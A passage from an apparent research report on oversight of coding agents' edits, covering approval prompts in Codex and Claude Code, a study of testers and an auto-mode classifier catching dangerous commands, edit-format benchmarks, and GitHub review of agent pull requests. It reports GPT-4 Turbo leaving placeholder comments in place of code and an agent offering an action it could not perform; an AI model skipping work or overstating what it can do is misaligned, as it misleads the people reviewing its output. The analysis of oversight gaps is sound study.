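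Lin's claim therefore holds only if the agent's patches were the only changes to those files after the first patch. Peal's design exists partly for the cases in which they weren't, since it counts the formatter's changes as something that the turn diff should catch. The two records compare as follows, assuming the August 2025 design:

| What happens during the turn | `fileChange` items | Turn diff |
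|---|---|---|
| The agent patches a line | The patch | The change |
| The agent patches a line and later patches it back | Both patches | Nothing |
| The user declines a patch | The patch, with status `declined` | Nothing |
| A formatter changes a file that the agent has patched | Only the agent's patch | The patch and the formatter's changes together |
| The user edits a file that the agent has patched | Only the agent's patch | The patch and the user's edit together |
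| A command changes a file before the agent first patches it | Only the agent's patch | Only the agent's patch |
| A code generator writes a file that the agent never patches | Nothing | Nothing |

This affects what is left to inspect a month later. Chen says Codex saves the event history so that a client can reconnect and rebuild the timeline. To keep the turn diff as well, a client should save each update as it arrives. The user can instead make a Git commit before and after the turn, which also records the generated files.

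Saving a history does not undo anything by itself. Codex has a `thread/rollback` method, but OpenAI describes it as removing recent turns from the conversation and adding a marker to the log, so it does not replace a saved copy of the files.

### What an approval covers

An `accept` in a log shows that the client accepted a particular item before Codex applied the patch, but not that a person read or understood the diff. For example, someone who sees the two removed lines in `withdraw` may assume that the check exists elsewhere. The approval also covers only the proposed patch, and a formatter can change the file a second later.

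The answer `acceptForSession` also covers later edits in the same session, so the user agrees to patches that the model hasn't written yet. Codex still sends an item for each edit, and the client can display the diffs afterwards, but the turn no longer pauses for review.

For commands, the user can give narrower lasting permission. Chen shows a VS Code prompt whose second option is to stop asking about commands that start with `pnpm test`. The four answers for file changes include nothing this specific, such as permission for one file only. A request may name a folder where the agent wants to write for the rest of the session, but according to a code comment in *[app-server] feat*, it is "unclear if this is honored today".

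A client can also turn approval off from the start. OpenAI's example of starting a new conversation sets the approval policy to `never` and relies on a sandbox, which restricts what the agent's tools can reach but lets the agent write in the project's folder. Such a sandbox can keep an agent away from the user's other files, but it can't stop the agent from deleting a balance check in a file it is allowed to edit.

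### How often people approve, and how closely they look

The best public figures on how often users approve such requests come from Anthropic, whose Claude Code has long asked for permission in a similar way. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

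An approval rate this high doesn't prove that people are careless. Most prompts are probably about harmless actions, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Measuring attention requires showing people prompts that they ought to refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group.

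The study also tested auto mode, in which a language model, called the classifier, replaces the approval prompt and decides whether to block each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed, and neither caught the remaining 110.

One reason to be cautious about these numbers is that Anthropic published them to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer at work. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these factors seem unlikely to reverse the result for commands.

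The study's implications for diffs are less clear. People might catch even fewer bad edits than bad commands, because a command that deletes a folder looks dangerous to anyone who reads it, while the deletion in `withdraw` looks dangerous only to a reader who thinks about what the function is for. But developers may take more interest in changes to their own code than in the hundredth shell command of the day. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything by reflex. Some of those rejections must have been about taste or approach, however, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

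As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The overall approval rate leaves out the actions these users were never asked to approve.

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has set another default. According to Anthropic's engineering post, auto mode allows edits inside the project's folder without running the classifier, because they are "reviewable via version control". Auto mode therefore does less to check file edits than readers might expect from the 89% figure. If an agent deletes the balance check from `withdraw` under these rules, the edit needs no approval from a person or the classifier, and nobody has a chance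 to notice it until they read a diff.

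## How well language models read and write diffs: the Diff-XYZ benchmark

A model must write each edit in a notation called an edit format before the agent can apply it to a file. Unified diffs are one such format, but many coding agents use others because models often make mistakes when writing unified diffs. The tests below measure how often models make these mistakes.

### The `withdraw` edit in other formats

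OpenAI's V4A format has the same markers as a unified diff but no line numbers. A forum post, *Responses API Patches function*, contains a developer's copy of the instructions that OpenAI's models receive. According to these, a line starting with `@@` can name the function or class that the change belongs to, and the model can add one to three unchanged lines on either side. The `withdraw` edit then looks like this:

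```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: account.py
@@ def withdraw(balance, amount):
     if amount <= 0:
         raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
-    if amount > balance:
-        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
     balance = balance - amount
+    log(amount)
     return balance
*** End Patch
```

If two classes each have a `withdraw` method, the model can name the class on one `@@` line and the method on the next. The tool accepts only text that follows a formal grammar, which requires a marker on every line of a change but can't ensure that the unchanged and removed lines match the file.

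Search-and-replace formats have no markers on single lines. The model writes a piece of the old text, followed by the text that should replace it. In the style of Aider, an open-source coding assistant, the same edit is:

```
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    if amount > balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    balance = balance - amount
=======
    balance = balance - amount
    log(amount)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
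```

Willison (2026) notes that Claude's edit tool uses search and replace. The deletion is harder to spot in this form because a reader has to compare the two halves and notice that the balance check is missing from the lower one.

The search text also has to occur only once in the file. If a `transfer` function contained the same three lines, a program couldn't determine which copy to change. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) measured this problem by having a program, rather than a model, convert 97 correct edits into each format. The unified diffs reproduced every edit, but search-and-replace failed on 11, all because the search text matched several places. A model can avoid this if it detects the repetition and includes more of the surrounding text.

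A model can also rewrite the whole file. This avoids having to match an edit to the existing text, but the model must copy every unchanged line correctly, which is slow and expensive for long files.

### Why the header is hard to write

A diff program counts the lines of a hunk after it has found the changes. A language model writes from beginning to end, so for `withdraw` it has to write `@@ -1,7 +1,6 @@` before the lines those numbers count. To get the 7 and the 6 right, it must work out in advance how many lines it will keep, remove and add. If it then leaves out the `return` at the end of the hunk, the counts should be 6 and 5, but the header is already written.

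The start numbers are a separate difficulty because, unless the harness numbers the file's lines, a model that edits line 801 has to count the 800 lines before it. For later hunks, it also has to track how many lines the earlier hunks added or removed.

### Aider's test of GPT-4 Turbo

Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy* describes an early comparison of edit formats, from 2023. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, often replaced working code with comments such as "...include original method body...". Aider collected 89 tasks from nine open-source Python projects to provoke this behavior. Each task asked the model to turn a class method into a separate function outside the class.

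GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 20% of the tasks with search-and-replace and 61% with unified diffs. It left lazy comments in 12 tasks with search-and-replace and 4 with unified diffs. The older GPT-4 from June 2023 improved from 26% to 59% with the same switch, even though 28% of the files were too large for it to read in full.

However, Aider tells the model to leave line numbers out of its unified diffs because GPT is, in Aider's words, "terrible at working with source code line numbers". It then treats each hunk as a search and replace, with the unchanged and removed lines as the search text and the unchanged and added lines as the replacement. The two formats therefore gave the program much the same information, so the gain must have come from how the model behaved when writing them. Aider guesses that a model is more rigorous when its output looks like input for a program.

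Aider also told the model to replace whole functions instead of single lines. Without this instruction, editing errors rose by 30% to 50%. Aider also tolerated many defects in the diffs, such as missing plus signs or wrong indentation. With that tolerance switched off, editing errors on an older set of exercises increased ninefold.

The test checks that the new file is valid Python, that the function exists and is about as long as the old method, and that the class has shrunk by about the same amount. Aider calls this a basic sanity check. It would catch a function body replaced by a comment, but probably not a wrong operator.

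### What Diff-XYZ asks a model to do

Two years later, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, tested how well models handle the notation when they don't have to decide what to change (*Diff-XYZ*, 2025). They took 1,000 real edits from 891 open-source repositories, 200 each in Python, JavaScript, Java, Kotlin and Rust. Each edit changes one file of 40 to 1,000 lines. About half of the edits have more than one hunk, and 81.5% both add and remove lines. The researchers called an edit small if it changes at most seven lines and large if it changes more than 24.

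The name refers to the equation X - Y = Z, in which X is the new code, Y is the old code and Z is the diff. The benchmark gives the model two of these and asks for the third:

- Apply: the model gets the old code and the diff, and writes the new code.
- Anti-Apply: the model gets the new code and the diff, and writes the old code.
- Diff Generation: the model gets both versions of the code, and writes the diff.

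The main score, exact match, is 1 if the model's code is identical to the right answer, ignoring blank lines, and 0 otherwise. A second score gives partial credit by dividing the number of distinct lines that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. If a model applies the `withdraw` diff but leaves out `log(amount)`, its exact match is 0, but its output contains five of the six correct lines, so its partial score is 5/6, or about 0.83.

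Many diffs can describe the same edit, so in Diff Generation the benchmark applies the model's diff to the old code and compares the result with the new code. It ignores the hunk headers, which contain the line numbers, unless it needs them to find the right place, which happens in less than 1% of the edits. A model can therefore get nearly all its line numbers wrong without losing points, although a program that is stricter about them might reject the same diffs.

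### The scores for unified diffs

These are the exact-match scores when the instructions included a description of the unified diff format:

| Model | Apply | Anti-Apply | Diff Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
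| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Every model in the table was worse at writing diffs than at applying them. The gap was small for GPT-4.1 and very large for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that applied diffs nearly as well as GPT-4o.

Some low scores arose more because the model answered in the wrong format than because it lacked ability. GPT-4.1 scored 0.92 on Apply when the instructions did not describe the diff format, but 0.81 with the description, because it then answered more than 10% of the tasks with a diff instead of the finished code. In Diff Generation, the description helped it a great deal. Without one, it scored only 0.34 because more than half of its answers were in V4A, the format OpenAI had trained it to produce.

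GPT-4o wrote a readable diff 97% of the time, but only 58% of its diffs applied to the old code and only 38% produced the right file. About a third of the diffs that applied therefore produced an incorrect file, though the errors were usually small, according to Glukhov and colleagues. Claude 4 Sonnet did much better, with 89% of its diffs applying and 85% producing exactly the right file.

### Search-and-replace, missing numbers and longer markers

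Glukhov and colleagues then compared four formats, giving the models a description and one example of each. Because the instructions differ, the unified-diff scores differ slightly from those above. The exact-match scores for Diff Generation were:

| Model | Unified diff | Without line numbers | Markers as words | Search-and-replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
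| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Search-and-replace scored highest for every model here except GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-4.1 models. The researchers suggest that the format helps because it has no counts to get right and an error in one replacement doesn't spoil the others. They also conclude that small open models gain little from any format, but this seems too pessimistic, since Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved from 0.06 with unified diffs to 0.28 with search-and-replace.

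The tasks were different, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Aider's. A model in Diff-XYZ can see the finished code, so it can't skip work by leaving a comment in place of code. Aider's unified diffs mainly reduced that kind of skipping, which Diff-XYZ doesn't measure.

The format with word markers starts each line with `ADD`, `DEL` or `CON` (for context) instead of a plus sign, a minus sign or a space. The researchers expected this to help weaker models, which may confuse a minus sign in the margin with one in the code, but GPT-4.1's score for writing diffs fell from 0.81 to 0.08. GPT-4.1 could still read the format, scoring 0.91 on Apply with the words and 0.90 with the ordinary markers. Claude 4 Sonnet scored higher on Anti-Apply with the words (0.93) than with the ordinary markers (0.82).

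The researchers conclude only that longer markers made the format more complicated to write. A likely cause is that models were trained on millions of lines with plus and minus signs and revert to using them. GPT-4.1's persistent use of V4A fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

Leaving out the line numbers lowered the scores of all the OpenAI models and hardly changed Claude's. This is surprising if line numbers are so hard to write. The researchers think the numbers help a model put its hunks in file order, even when the numbers are wrong. The scoring also matters, because wrong numbers don't lower a model's score in Diff-XYZ.

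### Training models on each format

In the study by Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, wrong numbers were much more costly. The researchers trained small open models on one edit format at a time and ran the edited code against tests. For the formats with line numbers, the program that applied the edits used only the numbers and ignored the unchanged lines around each change. These are the average pass rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Python tasks:

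| Edit format | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Whole file, no extra training | 48.7% |
| Whole file | 57.1% |
| Unified diff | 33.2% |
| Unified diff, with numbered lines in the input | 37.7% |
| Changes located by surrounding text | 54.4% |
| BlockDiff | 56.0% |
| FuncDiff | 57.3% |
| FuncDiff or whole file, whichever the model chooses | 58.0% |

After training on unified diffs, the model did worse than it had without extra training. Numbering the input lines helped only a little. Almost all of the number-based edits applied, since there was nothing to check them against, but a program that looks for coding errors found a lot of damage in the results. GNU `patch` would have compared the context lines first, so it would have rejected some of these edits or moved them to a better place. The study therefore probably overstates how badly unified diffs would do in practice, while Diff-XYZ understates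 the problem by ignoring most headers.

Locating changes by surrounding text closed most of the gap. Cheng and colleagues attribute the rest to hunks that start and end in the middle of a statement or block, which look unlike the code models learned from. Their two new formats use a syntax tree to extend each change to a complete unit of code. BlockDiff can rewrite a single loop or `if` statement, while FuncDiff rewrites at least a whole function. For the `withdraw` edit, FuncDiff would replace all seven lines of the function with the six new ones, much like the edits described in Aider's instructions to GPT-4.

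The arrangement of lines also affected the pass rate. FuncDiff's rate dropped from 57.3% to 47.7% when the researchers mixed removed, added and unchanged lines, as a unified diff does. It was 56.7% when they put all the old lines in one block and all the new lines in another. Mixed lines make a diff easy for a reviewer to read, so the notation that works best for the model may be harder to review.

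When a file is short, a diff that rewrites a function can take more text than rewriting the whole file. The researchers' method, AdaEdit, therefore trains the model on whichever version of each edit is shorter, the diff or the whole file. They report savings of over 30% on long code. On 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of code (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), AdaEdit with FuncDiff cut the output by about 26% compared with whole files and had a slightly higher pass rate.

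When choosing between BlockDiff and the whole file, the trained 7B model picked the shorter format 91% of the time. GPT-5, given only instructions and one example, did so 57% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so only 25% of the time, partly because it kept writing ordinary unified diffs when instructed to use BlockDiff.

### Tests of 2026 models

The Diff-XYZ scores above are for models that were in use in 2025. They answered without reasoning first and had one attempt each, so their scores shouldn't be used to judge the models in today's coding agents. OpenAI's current documentation for V4A, for example, uses GPT-6 Astra.

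Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *AiXapply*, tested two newer open models, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B, as well as DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model received a file and a fragment of updated code, and had to merge the two. Over 1,637 tasks, the share of correct results was:

| Model | Unified diff | Search-and-replace | Whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 74.9% | 91.6% |
| GLM-5 | 64.9% | 90.5% | 92.1% |
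| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.4% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

Some unified diffs still failed because of wrong line numbers or counts. Models were most reliable when writing whole files, but DeepSeek-V3.2 took 109 seconds on average to write one, compared with 14 seconds for a diff. Jiang and colleagues have an interest in this comparison, since their company, aiXcoder, uses a small model that writes whole files quickly. They also discarded tasks that the three large models almost always failed when writing whole files, which favours that format, but this removed only 2.4% of the tasks at that stage, so it can't explain a gap of about 30 points.

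Can Bölük, a security researcher who maintains his own coding agent, reached a similar conclusion in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026). He put small bugs into files from React, a JavaScript library, and asked 16 models to fix them with three edit tools. Some of the bugs were missing checks, like the one in `withdraw`. Nearly every model did worst with patches in OpenAI's style, and Grok 4's patches failed about half the time.

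In Bölük's format, the harness puts a line number and a short code computed from the line's contents in front of every line the model reads. To replace line `2:f1`, the model only has to copy that label, without repeating the old text. If the line has changed since the model read it, the code will usually no longer match, and the harness rejects the edit. Grok Code Fast 1 fixed 68.3% of the bugs with this format, compared with 6.7% using patches. This is one developer's benchmark of his own tool, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

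A newer model isn't necessarily better with an unfamiliar edit tool. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, found that when Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 used the edit tool of a coding agent called Pi, they sometimes added invented fields, such as `requireUnique`, to their requests, and Pi rejected those requests. Older Claude models didn't do this. In the rejected requests he inspected, the old and new text were exactly correct. When he continued one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's requests failed. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its models with Claude Code's own edit tool, which silently drops unknown fields, so the models never learn to leave such fields out. His evidence is indirect, because Anthropic doesn't publish how it trains its models.

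### What an exact match leaves out

These tests measure whether a model can make or describe a change correctly, not whether it can detect that the change is wrong. If Diff-XYZ included the `withdraw` edit, the correct Apply answer would be the six-line function without the balance check. A model that treated the deletion as a mistake and kept the check would score 0. In Anti-Apply, the model would restore the check, but only because the diff lists it. Diff-XYZ doesn't include the user's request, so the model couldn't determine that nobody had asked for the deletion.

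Running tests, as Cheng and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring what a user cares about. But a test suite would catch the missing balance check only if it included a test for withdrawing more than the balance.

A model that misreads a diff can hardly judge it well, so Diff-XYZ probably measures a skill that a model reviewer needs. Glukhov and colleagues leave the link between their scores and code review for later work. Strong models score high on the Apply task, so when they miss bad changes, the main reason is unlikely to be that they can't read the notation.

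### Showing the reviewer a computed diff

A harness can let the model write in whatever format works best and still show the reviewer a unified diff. Codex, for example, converts a V4A patch into a unified diff before asking for approval. In the aiXcoder plugin, the small model writes the complete new file, the editor compares it with the old one, and the user accepts or rejects the diff.

This matters most when the program that applies the edit is as tolerant of mistakes as Aider's. Suppose a model writes a patch to remove a function but leaves out one of the function's comment lines, a mistake that Aider describes as common. If the program applies the patch anyway, a reviewer who reads only the patch can't tell whether the comment is still in the file.

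Computed diffs also show accidental changes in a rewritten file. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote whole files, more than half of the errors that Jiang and colleagues classified were changes outside the part it was supposed to edit.

The harness should compute the diff from the exact contents it is about to write, before the user approves them. The model's own text is still worth logging. If the `withdraw` check disappears, a developer can use that text to find out whether the model deleted the check or the program applied a correct edit in the wrong place.

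## How people review agents' pull requests on GitHub

A diff helps only if somebody reads it. During a session, an approval request at least requires the user to respond before an edit goes ahead. On GitHub, the agent's finished work arrives as a pull request, and many projects let a maintainer merge it without commenting. GitHub records each pull request's comments, approvals and dates, so researchers can follow what happened to thousands of agents' diffs. These records don't show whether anyone read the diffs, so researchers have to infer that from reviewers' recorded activity.

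### The AIDev dataset

Most of this research uses AIDev, a collection of more than 932,000 agent pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan described in 2025. It covers five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Cognition's Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers usually study only the 33,596 pull requests in the 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again.

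Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, examined what happened to the agents' pull requests. The table combines their results with the counts in Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*. The merge rates for Cursor and Claude Code are approximate because they come from adding up the second paper's rates for each type of task.

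| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Median time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | under 1 hour |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 13 hours |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| Cursor | 1,541 | about 65% | – |
| Claude Code | 459 | about 59% | – |
| All five | 33,596 | 71.5% | – |

Maintainers merged 71.5% of the five agents' pull requests and closed 21.6% without merging them, while 6.9% were still open. Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of the pull requests, so the overall merge rate mostly reflects Codex. The other four agents together had a merge rate of about 51%.

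AIDev contains outcomes, dates and comments for a very large number of diffs. It doesn't show whether an agent opened a pull request by itself or a developer ran the agent, read its work and then opened the pull request. Its data ends on August 1, 2025, and today's agents run on much newer models.

### Fast decisions

Half of the Codex pull requests that reached a decision did so in less than an hour. People may have merged the diffs after a glance, or the developer who gave Codex the task may have already read the diff in Codex and opened the pull request only to merge it. The dates on GitHub would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to tell which happened.

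The second explanation might also account for some of the gap between Codex and Copilot. An agent that opens a pull request as soon as it starts work leaves its failures on GitHub, whereas a developer may be able to discard another agent's failures before anybody else sees them. Task type doesn't explain the gap, since Codex had a much higher merge rate than Copilot in every category that Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran compared.

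Nachuma and Zibran also examined which features of a pull request were associated with merging. Having at least one review had the strongest association. Larger changes were less likely to be merged, as were those with a force-push, which replaces commits that reviewers may already have read. Adding tests made no clear difference. These results don't show that reviews cause merges, because reviewers may spend their time on changes that already look promising.

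The study also included a close reading of 60 pull requests, half of them merged. In all 30 merged cases, a reviewer gave concrete feedback and the agent revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied. Of the 30 unmerged ones, ten failed over a disagreement about design and seven because the work was incomplete, but only two because the code was wrong or failed its automatic checks. These cases show what review of an agent can look like, but they can't represent the typical merge, since most pull requests in the dataset have no recorded review.

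### Claude Code and the same developers' own work

The merge rate of agents' pull requests is hard to interpret without a rate for human pull requests to compare it with. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for pull requests from February to April 2025 that contained the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". For each one, they looked for a pull request that the same developer had made in the same project without an agent. The final sample had 567 of each kind, from 157 projects.

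Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Of these, 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the human ones were merged without further changes. Revisions were about the same size in both groups. Most rejections with a stated reason were due to the project's circumstances, such as a better alternative or a pull request that was too big, rather than mistakes in the code.

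Matching pull requests by developer removes an important source of bias, since a project may trust one contributor more than another. But the developers chose which tasks to give to Claude Code, and they may have kept the delicate tasks for themselves. The human pull requests were also older on average, because the researchers had to go back as far as April 2024 to find enough.

In a sample of the merged pull requests, 39.9% of the Claude Code ones had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the human ones. They might add a feature along with tests, or fix a bug along with refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). Two removed lines stand out in a diff that is only supposed to add logging to `withdraw`, but they would be much easier to miss if the diff also reorganized the file, because a reviewer would then expect removed lines everywhere.

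### Who leaves a review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, sorted the same 33,596 pull requests by who had reviewed them. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both:

| | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
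| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviews by agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

So 84% of the agents' pull requests had either no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. (One figure in the paper's text is a misprint. It gives the share of reviewed pull requests with both human and agent reviewers as 40.34%, but the count is 4,034 out of 12,975, or 31.1%, as the paper's own table has it. The 84% doesn't depend on this.)

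In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing nearly the same share of agents' pull requests (30.1%) as of human ones (30.8%). The low human participation behind the 84% therefore seems to be a habit of the projects more than a response to agents.

Of the human comments on agents' pull requests, 25.9% were instructions to an agent, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with 1.6% on pull requests written by people. Duma and colleagues count nearly everything else as human review, including "lgtm", short for "looks good to me", so a pull request with a human review in these figures may have received only a comment like that.

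They also warn that a maintainer can read a whole diff and merge it without leaving a comment. The figures cover only recorded review, and people presumably read more than that. But an unrecorded reading is of little help to someone who later wants to know who took responsibility for the merged code.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that among pull requests people made with AI, those from contributors without ownership of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. For purely human pull requests, these contributors waited longer than core members. They may mostly use AI for small, safe changes, but that is a guess.

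### Why studies of the same pull requests disagree

Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran report that 90.6% of the pull requests in AIDev's popular projects have no review comments, as do 98.2% of those by Codex. Duma and colleagues found no review for 61.4% of the same set. The figures probably differ because the higher one counts only inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of the diff. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that Haider and Zimmermann analyzed inline comments from 3,177 agent pull requests in the same part of AIDev. That is 9.5% of the total, which leaves 90.5% without inline comments, almost exactly the share that Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran found.

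Acceptance rates vary for similar reasons. For Claude Code, Watanabe and colleagues report 83.8%, while Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran report 66%. The 66% figure averages the rates for nine types of task, so three performance improvements count as much as 250 new features. Counting every pull request equally gives the 59% in the table above.

That still leaves a gap of 25 points, and the two samples differ in several ways. Watanabe and colleagues left out pull requests that were still open, while the other study counts them as not accepted. Watanabe and colleagues also included smaller projects, with as few as 10 stars, and dropped 176 pull requests because they couldn't find enough human ones by the same developer in the same project. Dropping these probably removed many newcomers, whose work maintainers reject more often. We can't tell from the published figures how much each choice contributed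 to the gap.

Studies disagree on whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than people's. AIDev's human pull requests are a poor basis for this comparison because the dataset's creators sampled them to resemble the agents'. Duma and colleagues also removed 1,044 of these supposedly human pull requests because they came from bots or AI agents. A researcher who leaves those in, or who averages over all agents and so mostly measures Codex, can easily get a different answer from one who doesn't.

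The hardest disagreement is about review effort. Suppose Ana asks an agent to add logging, the agent opens the pull request under its own account, and Ana approves it. GitHub shows a proposal from one party and a review by another, but because Ana requested the change, she is arguably closer to an author checking her own work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether approvals like Ana's count as independent. In their data, 40.1% of agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who invoked the agent, while the corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

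A few prolific contributors can also shift the totals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. About 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI had a formal review by another person, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so it probably comes from a small number of people who submit a lot of lightly reviewed AI code. The unweighted figure is still the better one for a project that wants to know how much unreviewed code it has.

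Review habits are changing quickly. Agarwal and colleagues collected the projects' full histories and found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human pull requests. AIDev's data ends in mid-2025, so it may cover a period when review was unusually careless. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by Yu and others, which followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if projects tightened their rules while the people who review every day grew tired of reviewing.

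### Longer conversations about agents' code

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analyzed 278,790 inline conversations from 300 projects and found that conversations with human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds when an agent had written the code than when a person had.

The large total is a little misleading, since people were reviewing agents' code in only 6,519 of the conversations. The baseline was 1.76 comments per conversation, so an 11.8% increase brings it to about 1.97, or roughly one extra comment in every five conversations. Some of the extra comments had little to do with the code. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked for part of the change to go into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one but turned out to have no way of doing so.

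Of the conversations about human code, 47.6% led to a related code change straight after the reviewer's opening comments, compared with 17.5% of those about agents' code. Two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued after that point, and the 17.5% doesn't include changes that came later, so we can't conclude from it that agents ignore most feedback.

The study also excludes diffs that nobody commented on, because they have no conversation to measure. Its result could therefore hold even if agents' pull requests get less review overall. For example, a project's reviewers could merge nine agent pull requests without comment and discuss the tenth at length.

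### A company that doubled its output

Companies usually can't leave a pull request unanswered for months, as open-source projects can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

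The company reached the target after ten months, when the number of pull requests per active developer was 2.09 times the baseline. Not all of this was necessarily due to AI. The researchers' preferred estimate of its effect, which compares developers within the same month, is a factor of 1.46. For the reviewers the cause made no difference, because the pull requests arrived either way:

| | Before | At the end |
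|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and nearly all the additional work went into approvals without comment.

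Approvals without comments are at least recorded here, whereas AIDev doesn't record when someone reads a diff without commenting. But such an approval, like an `accept` in a Codex log, doesn't show whether anybody read the diff.

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, and received about 9% more human comments, than similar-sized pull requests by the same author in the same month. This suggests that reviewers find AI-written changes somewhat harder to deal with. The drop in commenting is consistent with this difference, since it affected all pull requests as the volume rose.

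As far as the researchers could measure, the thinner review did very little harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence about slower damage, because these measures miss any bug that nobody has noticed yet. If an agent deleted the balance check from `withdraw`, neither measure would change until somebody overdrew an account and a developer traced the cause.

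The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output. I expect the direction of the change in review to apply more widely, because AI can increase the number of diffs much faster than a company can train people to read them.

### Experiments on how people read diffs

Experiments can separate the effect of a diff from the effect of who wrote it, who read it and how busy they were, which GitHub records can't do. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review four pieces of code each, which gave 1,788 reviews. For each piece, the researchers kept the code the same and chose at random whether the page named a junior or a very senior author, and whether it mentioned that the author had used AI.

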